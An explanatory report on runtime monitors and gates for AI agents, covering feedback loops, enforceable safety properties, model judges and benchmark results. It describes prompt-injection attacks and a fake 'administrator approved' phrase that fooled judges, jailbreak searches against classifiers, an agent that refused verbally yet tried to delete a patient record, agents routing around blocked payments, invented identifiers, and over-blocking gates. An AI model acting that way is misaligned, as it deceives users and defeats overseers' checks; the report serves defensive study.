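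*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described a design in which an *autonomic manager* manages a piece of hardware or software by repeating four steps. It monitors the system, analyses the measurements, plans a change and executes it. The loop is called *MAPE-K*, after the initials of the four steps and the knowledge they share. According to IEEE's overview *Autonomic Systems*, it became the standard pattern for self-managing systems, which now include cloud data centres and telephone networks.

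Suppose a website runs on four servers that can each handle 100 requests a second. The manager measures 500 requests a second, calculates that the servers are overloaded, plans to add a fifth and starts it. The knowledge includes the capacity of a server and the response time the owner wants.

Kephart and Chess wanted such systems to configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves. In their example of repair, an accounting system installs five new software modules. Tests find wrong output in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. It then uses its logs to identify which of the three caused the trouble and sends a report to a developer.

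They also warned that autonomic systems would reduce human error in daily operation but "greatly magnify the consequences" of mistakes in the goals people give them. An attacker who changed those goals would gain more power than in an ordinary system, and many managers adapting to one another would not be guaranteed to reach a stable state.

### Corrections that arrive late

The website's manager could also fail in a simpler way, by ordering too many servers. If it runs its loop every minute and a server takes five minutes to start, the site will still be overloaded each time the loop runs, and the manager will order another server. It will have ordered five by the time the first is ready, although one was enough. The designer can prevent this by having the manager keep track of the servers it has already ordered.

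Delay can make a feedback loop unstable even if every correction goes in the right direction. Let e_t be the error at step t, and suppose the regulator subtracts k times the current error:

e_{t+1} = e_t − k·e_t = (1 − k)·e_t.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The error shrinks toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, that is, if k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1.2, each correction overshoots, but only by a fifth of the error.

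Now suppose the measurement arrives one step late, so the regulator uses the previous error:

e_{t+1} = e_t − k·e_{t−1}.

We can find when this loop is stable by trying a solution of the form e_t = λᵗ. This gives λ² − λ + k = 0, whose two solutions multiply to k. When k is above one quarter, the solutions are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates and its size changes by a factor of about √k per step. When k is between zero and one quarter, both solutions lie between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without oscillating. The loop is therefore stable only for k between 0 and 1. At k = 1.2, the oscillations grow by about 10 percent per step.

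The table shows what happens after a disturbance causes an error of 10 in a system that had no error before.

| Step | Current error, k = 1.2 | Previous error, k = 1.2 | Previous error, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −14.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 5.2 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 19.1 | −1.3 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
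| 8 | 0.0 | −10.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.0 | −25.5 | 0.6 |

Weaker corrections restore stability but make the regulator slower. The gain k must stay below about 0.62 if the measurement is two steps old, and below about 0.28 if it is five steps old. A team that tightens or loosens an AI agent's permissions according to last month's incident reports could have the same problem. By the time the team reacts to a run of misses, it may already have fixed the cause, and the extra restrictions would then mainly produce false alarms.

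Two regulators that are each stable alone can be unstable together. If each corrects the same current error by 1.2 times its size (k = 1.2), the combined correction is 2.4 times the error. An error of 10 becomes −14, then 19.6, and keeps growing in magnitude.

A regulator can avoid some of the delay by responding to the cause of a disturbance before any error appears. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces more heat. The brain also has a mechanism that reacts to a fall in its temperature, but this serves only as a reserve. A gate that checks an agent's proposed action also responds to the cause, while a person who reads the logs afterwards can respond only to the error.

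### Self-adjusting layers for language models and robots

Several recent proposals apply these ideas to AI agents. Among them, *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. It tests a group of language-model agents, each with its own MAPE-K loop to protect it from faulty or malicious partners.

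An agent converts each message from a partner into three signals, for normal behaviour, unexpected behaviour and known attacks. It combines them into a threat score between −1 and 1. When it plans its next action, it gives less weight to partners with high threat scores and low trust. It then acts and updates its trust in the partner. Agents also share their trust scores with randomly chosen partners, so a warning can spread through the group.

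The researchers tested the groups on programming, mathematics, translation, text evaluation and a simulated cooking game. In one test, they altered an agent's messages 20 percent of the time by swapping or negating words. With GPT-4o as the model, the group's score fell by 4.8 percent, and the group then recovered 93.4 percent of the loss. Under H-MAS, the best of the four comparison systems, the score fell by 21.6 percent and the group recovered 19.3 percent of the loss.

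In another test, the researchers replaced one agent with a malicious one and removed parts of the trust system:

| Trust system | Malicious agent identified (%) | Group decisions hijacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 65.4 |
| Each agent's own experience | 73 | 15.2 |
| Own experience and shared scores | 94 | 1.5 |

These results are promising but limited. All ten language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measured success at benchmark tasks, not whether the agents stayed within safety limits. The researchers leave collusion among several malicious agents to future work.

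Darabi and colleagues also acknowledge that the trust scores adapt poorly to change, because the evidence accumulates indefinitely. Suppose an agent has had 990 good interactions and 10 bad ones, all weighted equally. Its trust score is 990/1,000, or 0.99. If it then turns malicious, its score is still 0.90 after 100 more bad interactions and falls to 0.50 only after 980.

Part of the monitor's training data comes from the agents' own trust scores, because the system labels an interaction as abnormal if it caused a sharp loss of trust. If the agents wrongly came to distrust a partner, the monitor could also learn to repeat that mistake.

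*Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) proposes a robot regulator with five "gears", or levels of permission, which include observing, suggesting, planning and executing. A slower layer above the gears decides how much autonomy the robots should have. The researchers simulated 10,000 episodes with three robot arms in an assembly cell, basing fault sizes on measurements of real arms. The regulator detected 99.6 percent of anomalies, compared with 2.1 percent for a single-agent baseline. That baseline is easy to beat because it misses almost every anomaly, and the detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. The proof that the robots never collide depends on its stated assumptions.

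Stopping a robot is harder than blocking a message. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which also draws on autonomic computing, notes that a blocked message leaves nothing behind in the physical world. A robot that stops halfway through a task may still be pressing on something or standing close to a person, so its regulator has to account for positions and forces before it intervenes.

The broadest claims have the least evidence. *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a 2025 post by the engineer Chandel on the website of *Communications of the ACM*, argues that legal and compliance reviews are too slow for systems that make millions of decisions per second. Chandel wants such systems to interpret and enforce changing policies themselves. He reports that systems of this kind have processed "billions in value" more reliably than manual review, but gives no supporting data. A reader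 objected that the proposal puts oversight inside the system that needs it. Chandel replied that people would still set the rules, and that the system would stop and ask a person about anything complex or high-stakes.

### Why adaptation makes verification harder

Engineers can verify a fixed speed cap by checking one rule. To check a four-unit homeostat by testing, they would have to try 390,625 combinations of settings, which would take four and a half days at one second each. A ten-unit homeostat would take about three million years. Testing every combination would still not be enough, because switching between settings can make a machine unstable even when each setting is stable by itself. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover many settings at once, but it requires a precise description of how the regulator changes them, which is hard to provide when the regulator learns from experience.

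Adaptation also conflicts with Anderson's condition that a check be tamper-proof. A regulator that learns from an agent's behaviour gives the agent a way to influence it. For example, an agent that behaved well for 1,000 interactions could build up enough trust to get away with many bad ones.

Some designs therefore restrict how the regulator can change. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) lets a group of robots repair the part of a plan affected by a disturbance, subject to deterministic checks. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) treats changes to a safety layer like software releases, with separate steps for finding a problem, verifying a correction and rolling it out. These checks slow adaptation, and designers have to allow for the delay, as they would in any feedback loop.

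Another option is to put the adaptive part under a fixed limit. In the watering-can example, a learned program could choose any speed cap up to 0.25 metres per second, and a simple circuit would block anything higher. Engineers would not need to verify the learned program to know that the hands won't exceed 0.25. But if the robot needed to move faster to pull its hand out of a closing door, the program could not raise the limit, even if it had learned that doing so was safe.

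## Which limits can a run-time monitor enforce?

A monitor can tell from one measurement whether a command would break a speed cap. But many rules that people want AI systems to follow concern whole sequences of actions. A company might want its software agent never to send a message after reading a confidential file, and to answer every customer eventually. A monitor that can stop the agent can enforce the first rule, but it can't enforce the second, however much computing power it has.

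### What must never happen and what must eventually happen

"Never send a message after reading the file" is a *safety property*, a rule that something bad never happens. An agent violates it the moment it sends such a message, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Answer every customer eventually" is a *liveness property*, a rule that something good eventually happens. No record of the agent's actions so far can show a violation, because a customer who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow.

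*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) defines safety and liveness properties in terms of a *run*, the sequence of actions a program takes. A run that breaks a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Some rules combine the two, such as one requiring that a user eventually log in but never as the administrator.

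Whether a rule is a safety property or a liveness property does not depend on how dangerous it is to break. "Never print the letter q" is a safety property, while "the ventilator eventually delivers another breath" is a liveness property, although a patient's life depends on it. The ventilator rule is also too weak to be useful, because it allows any finite delay. A hospital would want the next breath within, say, six seconds. With that deadline, the rule is a safety property, because a monitor with a clock can detect exactly when the machine breaks it.

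### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof depends on the information available to the monitor. The monitor has a record of the steps so far but not of future steps, so it cannot allow a violation on the chance that a later step will repair it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps, or it would never stop the program.

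The monitor also has a record of only one run. Suppose a bank forbids its loan program from letting an applicant's sex affect a decision. Whether the program complied depends on what it would have decided if the applicant's sex were different, and the record of the actual decision does not contain that. Schneider shows that rules about information flow depend on such comparisons between runs, so a monitor cannot enforce them exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the program to read the applicant's sex, but this may also block legitimate uses of that information.

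The monitor for the confidential file needs only two states. It starts in "not read", where the agent may do anything. When the agent reads the file, the monitor moves to "read", and from then on it stops the agent if it tries to send a message. Schneider calls this kind of monitor a *security automaton*. The monitor works only if its designer has identified every way to send a message. For example, an agent could pass on the file's contents by requesting a web address that contains them.

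A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce some safety properties. Suppose no user may wait more than 60 seconds for a shared printer. A monitor can detect that a user has waited too long, but it cannot prevent this by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit were 60 program steps, the monitor could enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Likewise, a monitor can detect that the ventilator has delivered no breath after six seconds, but it needs a fallback that can deliver one.

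### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor can enforce more limits if it can do more than stop the program. *Edit automata*, a related paper, describes monitors that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action.

Suppose a program may move stock between two warehouses only if it records both the removal and the delivery. A program that has recorded only the removal is violating the rule, but it can still comply by recording the delivery. The rule is therefore not a safety property, and a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it without blocking legitimate transfers. An edit automaton can hold back the removal while reporting it to the program as successful. When the program records the delivery, the automaton carries out both actions. If the program never records the delivery, the removal never takes effect.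 Databases use a similar method for transactions.

The method works when every permitted run keeps returning to a point where the rule holds. It can fail for a rule as simple as "the program eventually closes every file it opens". Suppose a program opens files 1 and 2, closes and reopens 1, then closes and reopens 2, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it has held back.

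A monitor also cannot hold back an action that someone outside the program needs to see immediately. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with the reply, and then decide whether to send the email.

### From a written rule to a running monitor

Engineers often write rules about sequences in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". R2U2, a monitoring program for aircraft, spacecraft and robots, takes such a rule and a stream of measurements and produces a stream of verdicts. Its logic gives each temporal operator a time limit, so every verdict arrives within a known time.

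*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) uses R2U2 to monitor a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, a task much like the one in the Collins demonstration. One rule requires the speed to stay between 0 and 5 metres per second whenever the system is on and the aircraft is taxiing. Another allows implausible outputs from the network if they last less than two seconds. If an important rule is broken, a switch can replace the network with a fallback.

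A rule about the aircraft's direction shows how the translation works. Suppose that whenever the heading error exceeds 10 degrees, it must fall to 8 degrees or less within nine seconds:

always (error > 10 → eventually within 9 s (error ≤ 8)).

The arrow means "if … then". R2U2 breaks the formula into a tree of small observers. At the bottom, one observer checks whether the error exceeds 10 degrees and another checks whether it is 8 or less. Above them, the "eventually" observer waits for the second check to be true, and the arrow's observer combines the results.

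Suppose the monitor receives a reading every second, and the error jumps to 12 degrees at second 1. If the error drops to 7 at second 6, the "eventually" observer reports success at once. If it is still 12 at second 10, the monitor reports that the aircraft has broken the rule. By then, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second has drifted about 9 metres sideways.

The delay also determines how much memory the monitor needs. The check for a large error gives a result immediately, while the "eventually" observer may need nine more seconds. The monitor therefore has to store up to ten results from the faster branch until the slower one catches up. *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* (Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for these delays and queue lengths, so engineers can calculate the memory needed before installing the monitor.

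Kempa and colleagues needed such precision because their monitor had to fit into the space left on a chip beside the knee of Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. A fault in the knee's position sensor could be mistaken for a dangerously high force. The robot would then freeze mid-task until ground controllers found the cause. The existing version of R2U2 was too large, so they redesigned it. On Robonaut2 hardware borrowed from NASA, the new version distinguished the faults in real time without false positives.

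A correct translation does not help if the formula expresses the wrong rule. The formula that He and colleagues print for heading errors is meant to raise an alarm when a large error lasts more than about ten seconds, but it requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less. A brief error of 9 degrees therefore breaks the rule at once, although the monitor should tolerate it. In *R2U2 Playground*, Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025) say that the difficulty of writing rules that capture what a system should do is a barrier to using such monitors. Their web tool lets engineers step through a rule with sample data and see each verdict, which could reveal a mistake like this one.

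Some rules also need knowledge that a formula cannot supply. For example, a spot of dirt on the camera might mislead the steering network or make no difference, depending on where it is. In a flight simulator, He and colleagues found that the risky areas were near the horizon and close to the front wheel. A monitor can therefore ignore dirt elsewhere and avoid many false alarms. They did no tests outside the simulator and did not measure how often the finished monitor would be wrong.

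R2U2 can also detect failures that switching to a fallback cannot correct. One rule requires the aircraft to be near the end of the runway after four to five minutes. If it is not, the monitor can report the failure, but a fallback that stops the aircraft will not get it there.

### An assistant that handles email and payments

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the theory to language-model agents. The main example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under these rules:

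- Never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

A gate can enforce the payment cap exactly. Suppose the cap is €1,000, and the assistant has sent a supplier €400 and €500 today. The gate has stored a total of €900, so it allows another €100 but blocks €200. It needs a separate total for each recipient and day, and a clock that the assistant cannot change. The rule about revoked access is even simpler to enforce, because the gate only has to store whether the user has revoked access.

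Exact enforcement means that the gate lets no violation through, whatever the agent proposes, and leaves every permitted run unchanged. Ray proves that a gate that cannot undo an action after allowing it can do this only if the rule is a safety property and a program can work out, from the actions so far, whether the next one would break it. The gate may also use outside facts, such as whether an address is on the approved list, but the proof assumes that those facts are correct.

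"Every payment is eventually confirmed" fails this test. An edit automaton could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate cannot. If the gate allows the payment, the money has been sent and the confirmation may never come. Blocking the payment also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Letting the gate replace the payment with another action does not help.

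A designer can enforce a related safety property instead, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This limits the damage to one unconfirmed payment. But the assistant could no longer pay two suppliers at once, and one lost confirmation would block all later payments until someone stepped in.

### Rules that a computer can check in advance

One useful check before deployment is whether a gate's rules can ever block anything. If they can't, someone has probably made an error.

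Ray proves that no program can answer this question for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so answering the question would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in every case. A gate could still enforce these rules one action at a time.

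The checker can answer the question if counters only go up and the rules compare each counter only with fixed numbers. With a daily cap of €1,000 per recipient and payments in whole euros, every total above €1,000 has the same effect, so the checker has to consider only the 1,002 values from 0 to 1,001, where 1,001 represents any total above the cap. Each recipient has a separate total, so checking one recipient covers them all. Each day gets a new counter, so no counter ever needs to go down.

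This restricted language can express spending caps, rate limits, and rules such as "log in before opening an account". It cannot express "spend no more on travel than on supplies", because that rule compares two counters. Ray notes that such comparisons can make the question unanswerable again, even if the counters only go up.

### When the rule needs judgement

The gate cannot enforce the rule about personal data exactly, because it has no simple test for whether an email contains such data. "The tall man from flat 3 missed his dialysis again" contains no name but could identify someone. Ray therefore uses a *judge*, a language model that scores how likely each action is to break the rules. The gate blocks any action whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

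A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. Ray chooses the threshold using the judge's scores for known violations and a limit on the share of violations the gate may miss. The table shows average results for two small open models (3 billion and 7 billion parameters) on 60 example actions.

| Permitted miss rate (%) | 3B judge: misses (%) | 3B judge: false alarms (%) | 7B judge: misses (%) | 7B judge: false alarms (%) |
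|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 58 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 15 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 30 | 14.6 | 9 | 11.0 | 3 |

When at most 5 percent of violations may get through, both gates block everything because there are too few examples. If the designer has 15 known violations and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores, a new violation that resembles them has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6 percent, of scoring lower than all of them and getting through. Guaranteeing a 5 percent limit would take at least 19 examples.

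Longer tasks need many more examples. To keep the risk of any miss in a 20-action task below 10 percent, Ray's basic method requires a miss rate of at most 0.5 percent per action, which would take at least 199 examples. An agent that can repeat a blocked attempt also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

Ray also applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics that gives the lowest false-alarm rate any rule can achieve at each miss rate with the information available. A designer who wants fewer errors of both kinds therefore needs better information or a judge that makes better use of it.

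### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even a judge with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are violations. The judge misses 5 percent of violations and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of permitted actions:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted actions | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

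The judge raises 10,940 alarms, and only 950 of them, about 9 percent, are correct. A person who reviewed them would find about ten harmless actions for every violation and might start approving flagged actions without looking closely. If only 100 of the million actions were violations, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be correct.

Catching every violation would barely change the share of alarms that are right, since 1,000 correct alarms among 10,990 is still about 9 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 percent would help much more, because the judge would then stop 999 permitted actions and about 49 percent of its alarms would be right.

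### What the judge can see

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. The judges scored the text of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacks. Given a random ordinary task and a random attack, they scored the attack higher 66 to 86 percent of the time. Larger models were not consistently better. When Ray set Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to miss at most 10 percent of the attacks, it missed about 1 percent but blocked 78 percent of the ordinary tasks.

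The judges saw only the text of each instruction, not its source. The source can determine whether an action is authorised, because a transfer may be fine if the user asked for it but not if a web page did. In a separate test, Ray made 123 pairs with the same action and text, where the instruction came from the user in one version and from a tool's output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in only 15 pairs and scored both versions the same in the rest.

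An attacker can also change what the judge reads. Ray added a short phrase to each of the 35 attacks, claiming that an administrator had approved the action. With the threshold fixed, 8 of 11 judges missed clearly more attacks, and their miss rates rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 23 to 80 percent. Two Claude models missed fewer attacks, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

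This undermines a threshold based on past violations, because the new violations no longer resemble the examples. Such a phrase does not affect the payment cap, because the gate adds up amounts without reading the text.

### When blocking changes the next action

A gate also affects what the agent does next. Suppose two agents each propose a forbidden payment. Without a gate, both make the payment and finish. If a gate blocks it, one gives up, while the other tries to send the money with a different tool. Records made without a gate would look the same for both agents, although the second is much harder to control. Ray proves that one cannot in general determine how well a gate will work from such records, even together with the judge's error rates. The designer has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out.

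Ray did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo, using 949 episodes for each set-up:

| Gate | Tool calls blocked (%) | Successful attacks | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 | 25.4 |
| 7B judge, higher threshold | 12 | 30 | 24.3 |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78 | 4 | 18.0 |

The gate with the 3B judge prevented most attacks but blocked most of the agent's work. In the 560 office workspace episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85 percent of the calls and cut task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 percent. The reduction with the 7B judge was too small to rule out chance. The agent was weak, so these figures are poor evidence of how often attacks on current agents succeed.

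Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the other three settings and compared each one with and without a gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action sometimes led the agent into a different attack. But successful attacks without any gate fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs, so ordinary variation may explain some of these cases.

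## How well do run-time limits work on language-model agents?

Suppose a language-model agent that serves an airline's customers wants to cancel a reservation. The model writes a *tool call*, a short structured text that names the cancellation tool and the reservation number. Without a gate, the program that runs the agent passes the call straight to the booking system. With a gate, the steps are as follows:

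1. The program reads the tool's name and inputs from the model's output.
2. The gate compares them with its rules and may look up facts in the booking database, such as the type of fare.
3. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs and the model receives the result.
4. If the gate rejects the call, the tool never runs. The model receives a message with the reason and can try something else.

The gate checks the call because a model's other text is a poor guide to what it will do. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal. It then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record, which a filter that read only the refusal would have missed.

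### Rules, judges and caps

The simplest gates apply fixed rules, such as "block a cancellation if the passenger has already taken one of the flights". They run in milliseconds and give the same result for the same input, but they work only when the rule's author foresaw the problem and the relevant fact has been recorded.

A model judge can apply vaguer rules, though Ray's experiments showed that it produces both false positives and false negatives. Judges can still help a great deal against known attacks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in production. It combines an attack detector, an audit of the agent's reasoning and a scan of the code the agent writes. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate by 90 percent, to 1.75 percent.

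Caps limit how much an agent does, whatever it is doing. Yu and colleagues gave agents the harmless task of calculating an average profit from a file. One agent found the right answer early, then repeated the identical calculation until a ten-turn limit ended the run. The researchers propose a supervisor that detects such loops and stops them sooner, but they tested it only by replaying recorded failures from older models on four tasks.

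A spending cap works the same way. At Anthropic's launch price for Claude Fable 5, a step that reads 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and writes 1,000 costs 55 cents, so a $20 cap would end the run after 36 steps. Like an operating system's quotas, it would not prevent a harmful action in the first step.

### Rerouting to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards called classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user is told about the switch.

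This resembles a Simplex regulator, with the classifier as the monitor and Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Unlike a Simplex fallback, which engineers verify, Opus 4.8 is another large network that nobody can fully verify. It is safer mainly because it can give a malicious user less help.

Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic could therefore set the classifiers to be very cautious, accepting that they would catch harmless requests. At launch they caught almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. It let through many more everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic blocks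 some other requests without a fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but that figure does not measure how many flagged requests were harmless or how many harmful ones got through. In a test where the classifiers blocked requests instead of rerouting them, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks, but the test did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. In a separate programme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a general method of bypassing the safeguards, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

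Rerouting also makes outside testing harder. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

### Rules with a trigger, a check and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing fixed rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. For example, a rule can require the user to confirm when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider.

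One rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. If someone asks the robot to pour water onto a laptop, it can find a mug, fill it and carry it to the laptop, but the rule stops the robot before it pours. The robot can water a houseplant because the plant is on the list. This rule alone covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios in the test.

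Without AgentSpec, the simulated robot completed up to 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in a category. With 12 AgentSpec rules in place, it completed no dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Rules taken from an earlier project also prevented traffic violations in all eight simulated driving scenarios.

Wang and colleagues gave 750 risky instructions to an agent that writes and runs code, and it tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The paper's headline figure of over 90 percent matches these counts only if you leave out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw it had been told to write. The researchers also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless.

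Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, so the tests provide little evidence of how the rules would handle unexpected dangers. The researchers also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write rules from a tenth of the examples and tested those rules on the rest. For the household robot, 95.6 percent of the tasks these rules blocked were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71 percent of the dangerous tasks. One rule banned pouring altogether. For the code agent, the o1 rules caught 87 percent of the risky programs. The rules missed some because they protected only the system files named in the examples.

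Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds, while the agents needed 10 to 25 seconds per task. A response that waits for a person or consults a model takes much longer.

### A model that checks its own proposals

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how the whole task is affected when a checker blocks some of an agent's steps. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and a shop and must follow written rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. It covered 2,970 episodes with two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B.

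They compared three arrangements. In the first, the model called tools without checks. In the second, the same model served as planner, actor and checker, and the checker looked for general errors. In the third, the checker's instructions also included the company's rules. If the checker rejected a call, the actor received its criticism and could try again. After three rejections in a turn, the system accepted the last proposal anyway.

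An episode counted as safe only if an audit program found no violation in it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with the percentage completed safely in brackets.

| Model and setting | No checker (%) | General checker (%) | Checker with company rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 (0.0) | 25.3 (0.7) | 23.3 (0.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 (0.0) | 20.0 (0.0) | 21.5 (0.6) |
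| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 (0.7) | 26.0 (5.3) | 25.3 (4.7) |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 (2.6) | 5.5 (4.4) | 5.5 (2.9) |

The checker intercepted 94.1 percent of forbidden proposals from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, but almost no tasks there ended safely. Sah and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise violations but rarely find a permitted alternative.

The table supports the more limited conclusion that these models usually failed whether or not the checker intervened. Safe completion was between 0 and 2.6 percent without a checker, and adding one never reduced it. A rejection also made little difference to the chance of finishing a task. Among the 1,980 episodes with a checker, the agent completed 21.3 percent of those with neither a rejection nor a tool error, and 18.7 percent of those with a rejection but no tool error.

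Most of the violations in the shop were invented identifiers. In one episode without a checker, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but would not share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, the tool accepted the search, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The audit found invented identifiers in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop episodes. A checker that stopped 94 percent of all forbidden calls should have prevented most of these, so the two figures probably measure different things.

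Sah and colleagues point out that a text-only checker has trouble telling where an identifier came from. They propose a fixed gate that would reject any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call, but they did not test it.

The rule of accepting the last proposal after three rejections had little effect. Only 28 episodes reached that point, and the agent completed the task in one of them. The arrangements with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Some of the extra tokens went to the separate planner.

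### Four fixed gates at an airline desk

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, got a very different result on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's tools carry out any correctly formed request, even one that company policy forbids. When the agent cancels a non-refundable ticket, for example, the tool reports success. In 78 percent of gpt-4o-mini's failures (an inexpensive OpenAI model), the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

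The researchers added four short programs that read the database but cannot change it:

- The first blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow it.
- The second blocks baggage changes that break the allowance or charge the wrong price.
- The third blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The fourth blocks changes to a record that the agent has not yet read.

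The agent attempted each of 50 tasks five times. The gates raised its success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks completed in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 percent. Blocking forbidden changes improved task success here because such a change usually left the database in a state that counted as failure.

The gain came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, where the success rate rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

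The gates differed greatly in accuracy. In an audit of a slightly larger set, the cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, and 40 of those were false alarms. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all the gain, because success fell only when that gate was removed. But it fell by just 2 percentage points, far less than the 12.4 gained, so the gate's exact share is uncertain.

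This gate reads the database, so a customer cannot get an exception by persuading the agent. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted solution and failed all five times.

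The researchers also tested the gates with the stronger gpt-5.2, and success rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. They ran this test only once, and the uncertainty range for the gain extends almost to zero. Three tasks in which the gates intervened had worse results than without the gates.

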